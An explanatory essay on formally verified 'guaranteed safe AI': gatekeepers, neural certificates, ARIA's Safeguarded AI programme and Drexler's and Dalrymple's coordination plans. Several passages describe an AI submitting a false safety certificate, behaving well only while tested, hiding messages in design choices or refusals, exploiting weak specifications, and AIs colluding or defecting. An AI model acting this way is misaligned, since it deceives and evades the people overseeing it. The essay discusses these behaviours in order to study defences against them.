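Suppose a counter starts at 2 and moves up or down by 1 every second with equal probability. It stops when it reaches 0 or 100, and reaching 100 is unsafe. Checking every possible walk is infeasible, because a walk lasts 196 steps on average and there are about 10^59 sequences of 196 moves.

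An AI instead offers the function V(*x*) = *x*/100 as a certificate that the counter will probably never reach 100. The checker has to confirm three facts:

1. V is never negative.
2. V equals 1 at the unsafe position, 100.
3. V doesn't rise on average. From any position *x* between 0 and 100, its average value after one step is ½ × (*x* − 1)/100 + ½ × (*x* + 1)/100, which is *x*/100 again.

Since V starts at 2/100 and never rises on average, its expected value at any later time is at most 2 per cent. V is 1 for every walk that has reached 100 and is never negative, so the probability of having reached 100 can't exceed 2 per cent, however long the process runs.

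A dishonest AI might offer V(*x*) = (*x*/100)² instead, which would seem to prove a limit of 0.04 per cent. At position 2 this function equals 4/10,000. One step later it is either 1/10,000 or 9/10,000, an average of 5/10,000. The checker rejects the function because this average is higher than the value at position 2.

### Certificates for neural networks

Real controllers are more complicated. Suppose a neural network adjusts a valve at the water plant according to the water level and the flow. Nobody is likely to find a suitable V by hand, but developers can train a second neural network to serve as V. Ammann's 2026 thesis for the same programme calls this second network a neural certificate. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a separate program checks the finished certificate.

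The checker can cover the infinitely many combinations of level and flow by dividing them into small boxes and calculating limits on what both networks could output anywhere in each box. If V falls by 0.05 on average at the centre of a box, and the limits show that this figure varies by at most 0.03 within the box, then V falls on average everywhere in the box. If the check fails for some box, the developers train the networks further on examples from it and try again.

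The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals for each variable, two variables need 10,000 boxes and six need a trillion. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one remedy, which is to divide the proof for a whole system into smaller proofs about its components. This gives engineers another reason to build systems from distinct parts, as Drexler advised in 2019.

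These methods don't extend to the largest networks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program for testing software, says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also says that proofs become irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Defenders of formal verification mostly accept the point about size and propose to verify what a large model produces instead. Tegmark and Omohundro expected these products to be mainly conventional software, with neural networks used to discover the algorithms.

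### Eleven levels of verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades verifiers by the assurance they provide:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Runs tests, which may be improvised (1), standardised (2) or randomly generated from a template (3) |
| 4 and 5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, and at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
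| 6 and 7 | Searches in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 7 starts where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The paper requires level 8, 9 or 10 for a strong guarantee. The certificate for the random walk reaches level 10, but level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people can rely on the checker.

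Tests can also support a numerical claim, but they require many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well until the testing ended, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. A proof covers every case in the model, whether or not the AI can tell which cases are tests.

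### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis combines these pieces in a gatekeeper, a system that stands between a powerful AI and the world and allows only behaviour that meets the specification. The gatekeeper has three AI components, all of which start from general-purpose models. One of the thesis's examples is balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

As in the OAA, AI assistants first help engineers write the model and the specification. The thesis limits these assistants to roughly human ability. A training process then turns a powerful AI model into a grid controller that is both effective and easy to verify. This might involve reducing it to a smaller neural network. The third component searches for a proof that the risk stays below the limit under every starting condition the engineers consider plausible. If the proof fails, the checker reports an error or an example of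 unsafe behaviour, which the AI can use in its next attempt.

The gatekeeper's job continues after deployment. A monitor compares the grid's behaviour with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The backup must be able to keep the grid safe, since cutting off the grid's controller could cause a blackout. Hatfield-Dodds objected that such monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. This seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only while the model matches the grid's behaviour, and the monitor checks whether it does.

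### Problems with one correct answer

Dalrymple has since put more weight on products that people can use without the AI that made them. In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which can do useful work inside an engineered container. Inside a sealed computer, the AI writes a program and proves that it meets the criteria. People then take out only the program. It may contain small neural networks, each with a single job that people can check. This is close to Drexler's separation of a product from the system that makes it.

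The same method could apply to factories. Proving that a new genetic sequence is harmless would be extremely difficult, but proving that a factory's robots can make only protective masks, not drones, is a much narrower task. The masks would protect people whatever the pathogen was.

Dalrymple's tie-breaking criteria are meant to stop an AI from hiding messages in its choice among equally good designs. If a million designs for a mask are equally acceptable, the choice conveys about 20 bits, so a thousand such jobs could carry 2.5 kilobytes, about a page of text. With the tie-breakers, the AI has to prove that its design is the only best one, so it can choose only whether to answer or refuse.

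Refusals and delays could still carry a little information, though people could limit this by releasing answers on a fixed schedule. Even when a specification has only one solution, that solution can be harmful, so Dalrymple restricts the method to tasks where people can reliably audit what counts as a hazard. He expects the containers to hold for another 20 or 30 years, after which an AI might exploit unknown physics. But he says nobody can yet meet the highest computer security level defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

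When defenders of guaranteed safe AI debated their critics in early 2025, a sceptical reader asked what share of economically valuable work such restricted tasks would cover. Dalrymple later guessed, without giving a calculation, that tasks people could specify this tightly if they had enough time make up 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Applied to the $105 trillion that Tegmark and Omohundro give for the world economy in 2023, that is roughly $5 trillion to $13 trillion a year.

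### The case against guarantees

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the most detailed criticism. Dickson mainly objects that a proof is about symbols, whereas people want to know what will happen in the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They showed that part of the computer's design had no bugs for any permitted input, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

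The random walk has the same weakness. Its certificate contains no mistake in the proof, but it assumes that the counter is equally likely to go up or down. If the counter goes up 51 per cent of the time, the chance of reaching 100 is about 7.8 per cent, nearly four times the limit that the AI proved. At 55 per cent, the chance is about 33 per cent.

Biology is much harder to model than a counter. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to show all its effects. Even a perfect simulation would need starting data about a particular body. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon have strong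 guarantees against the most worrying AI threats, nearly all of which involve people.

Dickson also describes the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows such limits, but Tegmark and Omohundro write about AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons, so Dickson had some reason for this reading.

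### How the defenders answer

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be true and support a proof without predicting exact values. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50. Dalrymple later gave Labenz a similar answer.

If engineers couldn't measure the probability of an upward step in the random walk exactly, they could allow any value from 49 to 51 per cent, even one that changed at every step. A different certificate proves a limit of 7.8 per cent for that whole range. This guarantee is weaker but holds in more situations. The engineers still need evidence that the true probability stays within the range.

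*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how to include uncertainty about the model in the final estimate of a plan's safety. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for 100 steps has at least about a 90 per cent chance of being safe in reality (0.999^100). For 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37 per cent. Short deployments, with a new proof before each, are therefore easier to justify than long ones. This is another argument for bounded tasks, and it applies whatever the AI's goals are.

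The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to seize power would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the AI's predictions might sit in a neural network that nobody can read. And an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

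Human behaviour is especially hard to account for in these proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. For a self-driving car, the set could include every speed at which a pedestrian might step into the road. But a chatbot can affect people in far more ways. A set broad enough to be certain of covering what people actually do would include people who respond to harmless advice by hurting someone, so no chatbot could be proved safe.

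The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how a narrower specification can help. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered, in the discussion of Ammann's reply, that they had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else. This is much more feasible, but weaker than the 2023 paper's claim. It relies on the board's judgement, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence.

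Dickson then asks how a buyer would know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof. It could have a hidden circuit or a manufacturing fault, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. They leave it to future research to prove that such sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Ammann's 2026 thesis also treats it as an open question how outsiders can know that a proof belongs to a particular system.

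Tegmark and Omohundro give a further reason to insist on proof. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile superintelligence may find. A computer has a finite number of states, so any true claim about which states it can reach has a proof, even if the proof is just a list of every case. But the list may be too long for anyone to write down, so a system without a *known* proof may be safe even though its owners cannot be sure.

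Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about the wider debate is harder to answer. The complaint is that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. Even so, a proof about a power grid would be little evidence that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a general assistant.

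### What AI-written proofs have achieved

Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models of the world. His forecast about proofs has come true. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath theorems in 2020, and a system from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Ammann's 2026 thesis cites two advances from 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to break a theorem into smaller goals, and a paper in *Nature* described a system that wrote formal proofs at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad. The machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in 2026.

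The provers are also less specialised than the researchers had planned. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed an AI that would train only on mathematics and computer science and act only through a proof checker, so that it would know little about the outside world. That would have been a service in Drexler's original sense. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem instead ran on a general-purpose model, which may know a great deal about people and computer security. The container therefore matters more, but the checker protects against false proofs equally well.

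Progress with software is less complete. In HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components had already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the labour of writing proofs grew too fast as systems got larger. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that AI was producing software far faster than anyone could verify it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had rewritten a 16,000-line scientific toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann expects AI-written proofs to close this gap, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity.

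In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, which funds the programme, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as an early demonstration. He also expected proof checkers to be useful in training. An AI rewarded for passing tests can write code that works only on those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

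An AI can still exploit a poor specification. If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification is complete once it also requires the output to contain the same items as the input. A firewall needs a precise account of what an attacker can do, as well as hardware that behaves as the proof assumes. The water plant also needs a model of its river. AI can help write that model, but only measurements can confirm it. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody has yet written a specification and a model of human behaviour good enough to make a proof useful.

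## What the proposals do about developers who build unrestricted agents

A proof protects people only from systems whose developers seek one. Even if one company runs all its AI through a gatekeeper, a competitor can still train an agent with open-ended goals and release it. Drexler concedes in the 2019 report that services would ease the problem of controlling such agents but not solve it. He proposed building defences strong enough to make a hostile agent fairly harmless. Dalrymple originally wanted everyone who could build an unrestricted agent to agree not to.

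### Building the defences first

Drexler explained his answer during his 2022 argument with Yudkowsky about collusion. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that developers could keep fairly weak AI systems from cooperating with each other, but he didn't see what use such systems would be. In his view, they would have to do something drastic enough to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later.

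Drexler replied that the systems Yudkowsky called weak could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and attack-and-defence exercises. People could use these systems to design defences and install them before dangerous agents existed. The defenders could commit as many physical resources as they liked and limit what later attackers could obtain. They would also keep commissioning the best attack plans available to find remaining gaps. Plans made by stronger agents would then have little effect.

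Whether this works depends on how long the defences take to install. Suppose a country has 10,000 water plants, and AI designs a secure controller for them in a week. If engineers can fit it in 500 plants a month and a hostile agent appears after six months, they will have protected only 3,000 plants. A better AI designer would hardly change that number. Drexler expects AI to speed up production and installation too, but those stages depend on factories, permits and work crews.

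Another participant agreed that bounded systems could do the job, but expected less careful researchers to build a more integrated system first, partly because it might be much cheaper to develop. Someone else objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring the experiments and physical labour that any radically new technology needs, even with a superintelligence in charge. This work would slow attackers as well as defenders, though an attacker who exploits flaws in existing software can skip most of it.

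### Defensive stability and structured transparency

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes the intended result as defensive stability, a state in which each side can verify that the others' systems are defensive, and defence is so much stronger than attack that attacking is pointless.

Verification matters because of the security dilemma, in which one country's preparations to defend itself look threatening to its neighbours, who then arm themselves too. Drexler's plan could easily trigger this, because if one country moved first to restrict other people's resources, its rivals probably wouldn't see the move as defensive, even if the country described it that way.

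Drexler's remedy is structured transparency, which means revealing particular facts while protecting everything else. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of AI training runs. Software in each country's data centres could read the complete logs but report only whether any run had exceeded the limit, once a month. Both governments would have to approve any change to what it reports. His list of tools includes this kind of shared permission, automatic redaction, and limits on how often anyone may query the system.

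The method works only on data centres that the inspectors know about. Dalrymple pointed out in The Cognitive Revolution's interview that a government can hide a data centre under a mountain, and that AI development can't be detected from ground tremors the way a nuclear test can.

### Whether large gains weaken the motive to race

Drexler also argues that countries have less reason to fight over shares of resources when the total is about to grow enormously. Suppose two countries each have 1 unit of resources and value every doubling equally. If they cooperate, they split the enlarged total equally. A country that tries to dominate gets 90 per cent of that total if it succeeds and keeps only its original unit if it fails.

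| Growth in total resources | Equal share | Winner's share | Chance of success that justifies the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 3.6 | 54% |
| 10 times | 10 | 18 | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1,800 | 92% |

Drexler thinks nobody could justifiably be that confident of winning an AI race, because secret programmes and sudden advances make each side's strength so uncertain. He limits the claim to a single large gain valued in roughly this way, so it wouldn't apply to a long series of small gains or to a leader who cares mainly about being ahead.

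The calculation also assumes that the other country will cooperate. If it races anyway, the equal share is impossible, and a country that holds back may end up with very little. Drexler accepts that abundance gives countries a motive to cooperate but doesn't make them secure, so he also wants the defences and the inspections. He doesn't expect governments to adopt any of this soon, but he wants analysts to work out the plans now in case a crisis changes leaders' minds.

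### Dalrymple's agreement

Dalrymple's plan needed cooperation much earlier. His 2022 post required a coalition large enough to implement the Open Agency Architecture, and every member had to be better off for joining. In *AI Neorealism*, a companion post, he was optimistic that the main developers would negotiate to adopt a good enough safety strategy once they saw one, even if it was less competitive than unrestricted AI.

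Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme proposed a sequence of steps. Researchers would first show that gatekeepers worked and made money. The leading players would then agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In less than 15 years, they would use those systems to build defences against rogue AI, after which it would be safe to release unrestricted agents. Until then, each player's AI would produce certificates that the others could check. Cryptography might let a player prove that its system complied without revealing how the system worked, but the proof would not show whether the player had a second, secret system.

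The thesis tests the agreement with a simple game in which two players each choose safe design or unrestricted AI. An accident scores 0, and a player scores 1 by winning the race with unrestricted AI that turns out well. Safe design has a 0.6 per cent chance of an accident and earns about 17 per cent of the usual economic value for ten years. A player who chooses safe design while the other chooses unrestricted AI has a 5 per cent chance of winning the race. A player who loses to a successful unrestricted rival keeps a tenth of the winner's value.

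The thesis put the chance of an accident with unrestricted AI at 50 per cent. The last column of the table uses the same formulas with a 5 per cent chance.

| Own choice | Other player's choice | Expected score at 50% accident risk | Expected score at 5% accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Safe | Unrestricted | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Unrestricted | Safe | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.28 | 0.52 |

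At 50 per cent, breaking the agreement lowers a player's score from 0.66 to 0.51, so neither player has a reason to break it if the other keeps it. But neither wants to be the only one keeping it, so the players mainly need to reassure each other. At 5 per cent, breaking the agreement raises a player's score from 0.66 to 0.94. Both would still do better if both kept the agreement than if both raced, but somebody has to catch and punish players who break it.

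With the thesis's other figures unchanged, the switch comes when the accident risk falls below about 34 per cent, or below about 9 per cent if the players discount future gains by 1 per cent a year instead of 5.33 per cent. The agreement therefore depends on people either believing that ordinary AI development is very dangerous or being unusually patient.

### Why Dalrymple gave up on it

By 2026 Dalrymple no longer thought the agreement was politically feasible, though he still thought the technical method was feasible. He gave two main reasons in the interview.

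The first was China's effort to make its own advanced chips. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Dalrymple cited a late-2025 Reuters report of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to end China's dependence on them. He argued that the effort ruined the case for slowing down together even if it failed, because China's leaders had good reason to expect it to succeed. A chip bottleneck makes an agreement easier to enforce, since outsiders can estimate how many chips each country has, but a country that expects to escape the bottleneck has less reason to accept limits now.

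This is a plausible obstacle, but Dalrymple's claim that it "completely ruins game theory" seems too strong. In his 2024 game, a rival with more chips could still prefer a shared restriction if it thought unrestricted AI would probably kill everyone.

His second reason was that he thought alignment was going well enough that governments and companies now feared their own AI less than they feared a rival secretly breaking the deal. He said coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50 per cent or more, but his own estimate of the chance of doom had fallen below 5 per cent. He admitted that his optimism rested less on published evidence than on his impressions from talking to the models, and other people can't check those impressions. A major accident that was clearly not misuse could still change people's minds, but he considered that unlikely.

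### ARIA turns towards resilience

Ammann's 2026 thesis similarly concludes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely". It states that ARIA's programme will try to make society more resilient instead.

A statement on ARIA's programme page adds another reason. The programme had planned to demonstrate a much safer way to provide AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan rested partly on the hypothesis that developers might not offer open access to high-risk dual-use AI, which people can use for harm as well as good. ARIA says the rapid advance of AI has proved this hypothesis false. Once anyone can use a powerful general model, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to put one in front of their own system.

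The new plan is close to Drexler's. The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed in ARIA's 2025 interview, for instance, doesn't require the attacker's developer to agree to anything. Dalrymple considers cyberattacks unusually suitable for this approach because defenders can, in principle, shut them out completely. For biological attacks, which are harder to stop, he suggests protective masks and buildings with air pressure high enough to keep particles out. Somebody would have to manufacture and install these on an enormous scale.

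### A coalition of aligned AIs

Dalrymple now expects rogue AI to appear regardless of what anyone agrees to, but he also expects many aligned AIs. He thinks the aligned ones will have similar goals and can therefore combine, while rogue AIs will each have different goals. The aligned AIs would prove things to one another, build reliable software together and defend against the rogues, with help from the tools that ARIA is funding.

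Companies would have a commercial reason to put their agents in the coalition, because most of the work would be ordinary business software sold at a profit. The agents would also spend part of their time on public goods, such as formally verified operating systems for phones. A council of between 5 and 31 centres of power would agree on common rules. Its members would have different underlying models and different standing instructions, so that one company's training mistake couldn't corrupt a majority of them.

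Dalrymple gives the example of 20 AIs that each have a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on any day. If they defect independently, a majority will practically never do so on the same day. But suppose 1 per cent of each AI's risk comes from a fault that all 20 share. Then they all defect together on one day in 100,000, or about a 3.6 per cent chance within ten years. Dalrymple thinks different instructions would probably provide enough diversity, though he would like different models as well. One reason to doubt this is that researchers have found strong correlations between the errors of different companies' models, although those studies measured mistakes in judgement rather than defection.

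It is also unclear what the members could prove about themselves. An AI can prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody can yet prove in the same way that a large model has good intentions. The coalition could use software from a member it didn't trust if the software had been checked, but it would need another way to decide who should sit on the council.

Dalrymple's coalition needs AI systems to be very good at making deals with each other, which is in some tension with Drexler's proposals, because Drexler wants them to find this hard. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would learn to verify each other's commitments while people couldn't follow what they were doing, and Dalrymple himself says people would find it hard to understand what was going on in his coalition.

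When Labenz asked how the coalition would start, Dalrymple acknowledged "a bit of a gap in my strategy". He hoped that one of many experiments would succeed by chance. Moltbook, an earlier platform where AI agents could meet, spread quickly, but many owners withdrew their agents when they gained nothing from it. He expected the coalition to need at least several months, and probably a year or two, before it could defend anyone. He predicted that damage from cyberattacks would rise sharply in the meantime. He also expected armed forces to build very dangerous AI regardless, because an aligned model would refuse much of what they wanted.

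He still considered a narrower deal between the United States and China feasible. Both countries could stop releasing their most capable models for public download and offer them only to vetted organisations or through services that block dangerous requests. This would hinder terrorists and criminals. It would not restrict agents that the two governments built for themselves, which is largely why they might accept it.

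### The calls for pacing in 2026

Dalrymple gave the interview before September 2026, and calls to slow AI development grew afterwards. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. This is some evidence against Dalrymple's view that the companies no longer saw a slowdown as in their interests, though it is easy for them to support one in public.

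Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed American legislation. Outsiders would test frontier models, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The same month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

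Each proposal would supply part of what Dalrymple's original design needed. The tools in the employees' letter could help countries check that others were complying. Amodei's blocking power would provide enforcement, but only within one country. Burnham's compact might bring in enough countries, though so far it offers principles rather than limits on computing. An international body that controlled most advanced chips would come closer, but China's chip programme would make such a body harder to set up.

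None of the three would require developers to keep superhuman AI inside verified systems, and the tools for doing so aren't ready in most fields. A 90-day wait is also only about one-fortieth of the ten years in Dalrymple's game.

The proposals could do more to revive the agreement by changing what governments believe about the risk. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If leaders in both countries came to believe this was likely, each side would again have an interest in keeping an agreement.

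Pacing suits Drexler's plan better, because his defenders can use even a short delay. In the water plant example, a 90-day delay would let engineers protect about 1,500 more plants if somebody had already designed the controllers and paid for the installation.

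## What happened to the people and funding after the institute closed

Drexler and Dalrymple were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute when they developed their open agency proposals. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, fourteen months after Drexler published his proposal. By then Dalrymple was running a £59 million government programme based on his own design. Drexler's model still depended mostly on his own writing.

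### Why the institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, in its closing statement. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

The institute wasn't short of money. Sandberg reports that the funder Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of that stayed unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and then froze them. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after the funder and the university had both approved it, and staff called that amount of work "the Oxford". Sandberg also admits that the institute neglected university politics and several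 times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages.

Oxford has said much less. According to Asterisk, the university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. One former employee said the institute had constantly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative.

The freeze probably affected the ideas more than the closure did, because it drove researchers away years earlier. The AI governance team, the institute's largest, left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Two people from that team were among the five who wrote a 2020 paper on structured transparency, so that idea had supporters elsewhere. Drexler later made it part of his plan for verifying agreements between countries. Dalrymple took his architecture with him in 2023. The services model and Drexler's version of open agency had no comparable new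 home.

### Where Drexler and Dalrymple worked

| Year | Drexler | Dalrymple |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Joins the institute | |
| 2017 | At the institute | Joins the software company Protocol Labs, half-time |
| 2021 | At the institute | Joins the institute and stays at Protocol Labs |
| 2022 | At the institute | Publishes the Open Agency Architecture in December |
| 2023 | Publishes the open agency model in February | Leaves both jobs and becomes a programme director at ARIA |
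| 2024 | The institute closes in April; writes *AI Prospects* | Programme director |
| 2025 | Continues *AI Prospects* | Programme director |
| 2026 | Senior research fellow at RAND Europe | Programme director, then technical adviser from early in the year |

The dates for Dalrymple come from the CV he publishes under the name davidad. His appointment at the institute fell during the hiring freeze, which the faculty occasionally relaxed after negotiation.

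Drexler's *About the Author* describes his work at RAND Europe as research on the geopolitical effects of advanced AI. He also advises GovAI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Forethought and GovAI each list him as an affiliate in a short profile titled *Eric Drexler*. None of these positions comes with a programme to build what he proposed.

### Drexler's essays

In the year from June 2024, Drexler published twelve essays in the online series *AI Prospects*. Half were about strategy between countries, including arms races, the sharing of future wealth and ways to force rivals into deals that benefit both. Only two, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* and a piece on specialisation, directly continued the argument about how to organise AI systems. The others were mostly about technology. In one, Drexler asked what would follow if flawless software became easy to produce, and in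 another he argued that AI progress tends to go around obstacles that look immovable.

After the Future of Humanity Institute closed, Drexler continued some of his work from its last years. In 2021, the institute had published his technical report on a language for intelligent machines, which would let AI systems keep knowledge outside their neural networks. He returned to the subject in March 2025 with an essay on "large knowledge models".

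Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who ran the institute's programme for young researchers until 2021, had been reading Drexler for more than a decade when he wrote *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He loves the work but warns that it is abstract and dense. Drexler also challenges the concepts readers use to think about AI, often without saying so. A reader who expects "the AI" to be a single agent may therefore mistake an unfamiliar claim for a simpler one that fits that expectation, and then reject the simpler claim for an obvious reason.

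Cotton-Barratt suggests reading a whole Drexler essay for its general shape, then returning to single paragraphs and testing them on concrete examples. He advises against working through it line by line, because one part of Drexler's challenge may make no sense without the rest. He also explains that Drexler is usually trying to show people what they could build, so that they can choose better, rather than predicting how they will build AI or prescribing how they should.

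That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the work hard to use. Cotton-Barratt lists questions that Drexler mostly leaves aside, including which effects of AI will come first, whether a few companies will dominate, and what technical or policy work would be most valuable. A government official or funder would probably ask those questions first. One participant in the 2019 debate about the services model complained that Drexler had ignored such questions even when people asked him. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler might think others are better placed to answer them and might find them a distraction from his main message.

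Cotton-Barratt once hoped that other writers could translate Drexler's work for wider audiences, but he has lost faith in that. He compares the essays to a mathematical proof, which students have mastered only when they can derive it themselves. He thinks readers would similarly have to work out Drexler's ideas for themselves and then publish their own versions. Cotton-Barratt had done this in several articles, including *Decomposing Agency*, though he had the advantage of being able to talk to Drexler.

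### Who read them

In his final report, Sandberg calls *Reframing Superintelligence* influential and says it anticipated many later developments. He was a colleague, so this is a friendly assessment. Nathan Labenz told Dalrymple in 2026 that he was a big fan of the paper's idea of safety through narrowness.

Readers who discussed *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* online disagreed about whether the newer essays were worth the effort. One had just recommended Drexler to someone who was dividing up tasks as a way to do AI control, which means using AI systems safely without trusting them. The reader said Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* had changed their view of existential risk from AI more than anything since the release of ChatGPT.

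Another reader objected to Drexler's record, saying that he did worst of seven futurists who made predictions in 1995 about the next 30 years. He had expected working molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, the revival of frozen bodies and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. A defender answered that in 1986 Drexler had predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, which hardly anyone else imagined. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was recommending the essays to stimulate thought, not asking anyone to defer to Drexler.

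The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust Drexler's dates. They matter less for his argument about bounded tasks, which includes no dates and which readers can check for themselves. But the critic's broader complaint was that Drexler had made persuasive arguments before about what the future would look like, and it had turned out differently. That is a fair reason to check his arguments carefully even when they are elegant.

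Drexler worked with Claude to produce the January 2026 essay that was supposed to tie the series together. Several people on another forum found it vague and full of large metaphors. Cotton-Barratt agreed that it was a poor place to start and slightly changed his recommendation.

### From a design to a £59 million programme

Dalrymple's architecture became much easier to fund once he joined the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives its programme directors a budget and lets them change course. His first thesis for Safeguarded AI appeared in early 2024 and included a plan to make gatekeepers standard. The £59 million programme, which received no funding from the institute, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

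It began with three technical areas:

| Original area | Plan | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Develop the theory, software and interfaces for world models and proofs, and study how society should govern them | Renamed "tooling", with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | Give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the AI for a general gatekeeper workflow | Cancelled |
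| Applications | Use gatekeepers in fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | Second phase dropped; new work starts with cybersecurity |

The £18 million machine-learning award was about 30 per cent of the budget. ARIA had planned it in two phases, with up to five teams spending three and a half months on full proposals before one organisation received the money. The winner would have needed strong governance and security.

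In ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why nobody would get the money. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought general models would soon acquire most of the abilities the award was meant to develop. With applications about to close, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible. They called the chief executive, who agreed.

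ARIA was sensible not to spend £18 million on abilities that much richer companies were about to develop anyway. But the award was also supposed to put a well-governed non-profit in charge of combining the pieces into a working gatekeeper. A general model that writes excellent proofs doesn't do that by itself, and AI companies have no obligation to do it. ARIA moved the money into tools that anyone can use, which leaves assembling them to whoever wants to do it.

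### Ammann takes over

Early in 2026, ARIA announced that Dalrymple had decided to become the programme's technical adviser and that Nora Ammann would succeed him as director. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it officially began. ARIA kept the existing contracts for the tools but cancelled the second call for applications in physical systems. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and a few that had made exceptional progress might get extensions.

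Dalrymple left the directorship of Safeguarded AI but not the programme, though some accounts say that he left. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him mention a "departure thread" that he posted in April 2026. But Ammann's programme page, which already includes the new thesis from May, still lists him as technical adviser. In the interview, he says that "Nora now leads" the programme but describes its plans as "our" work.

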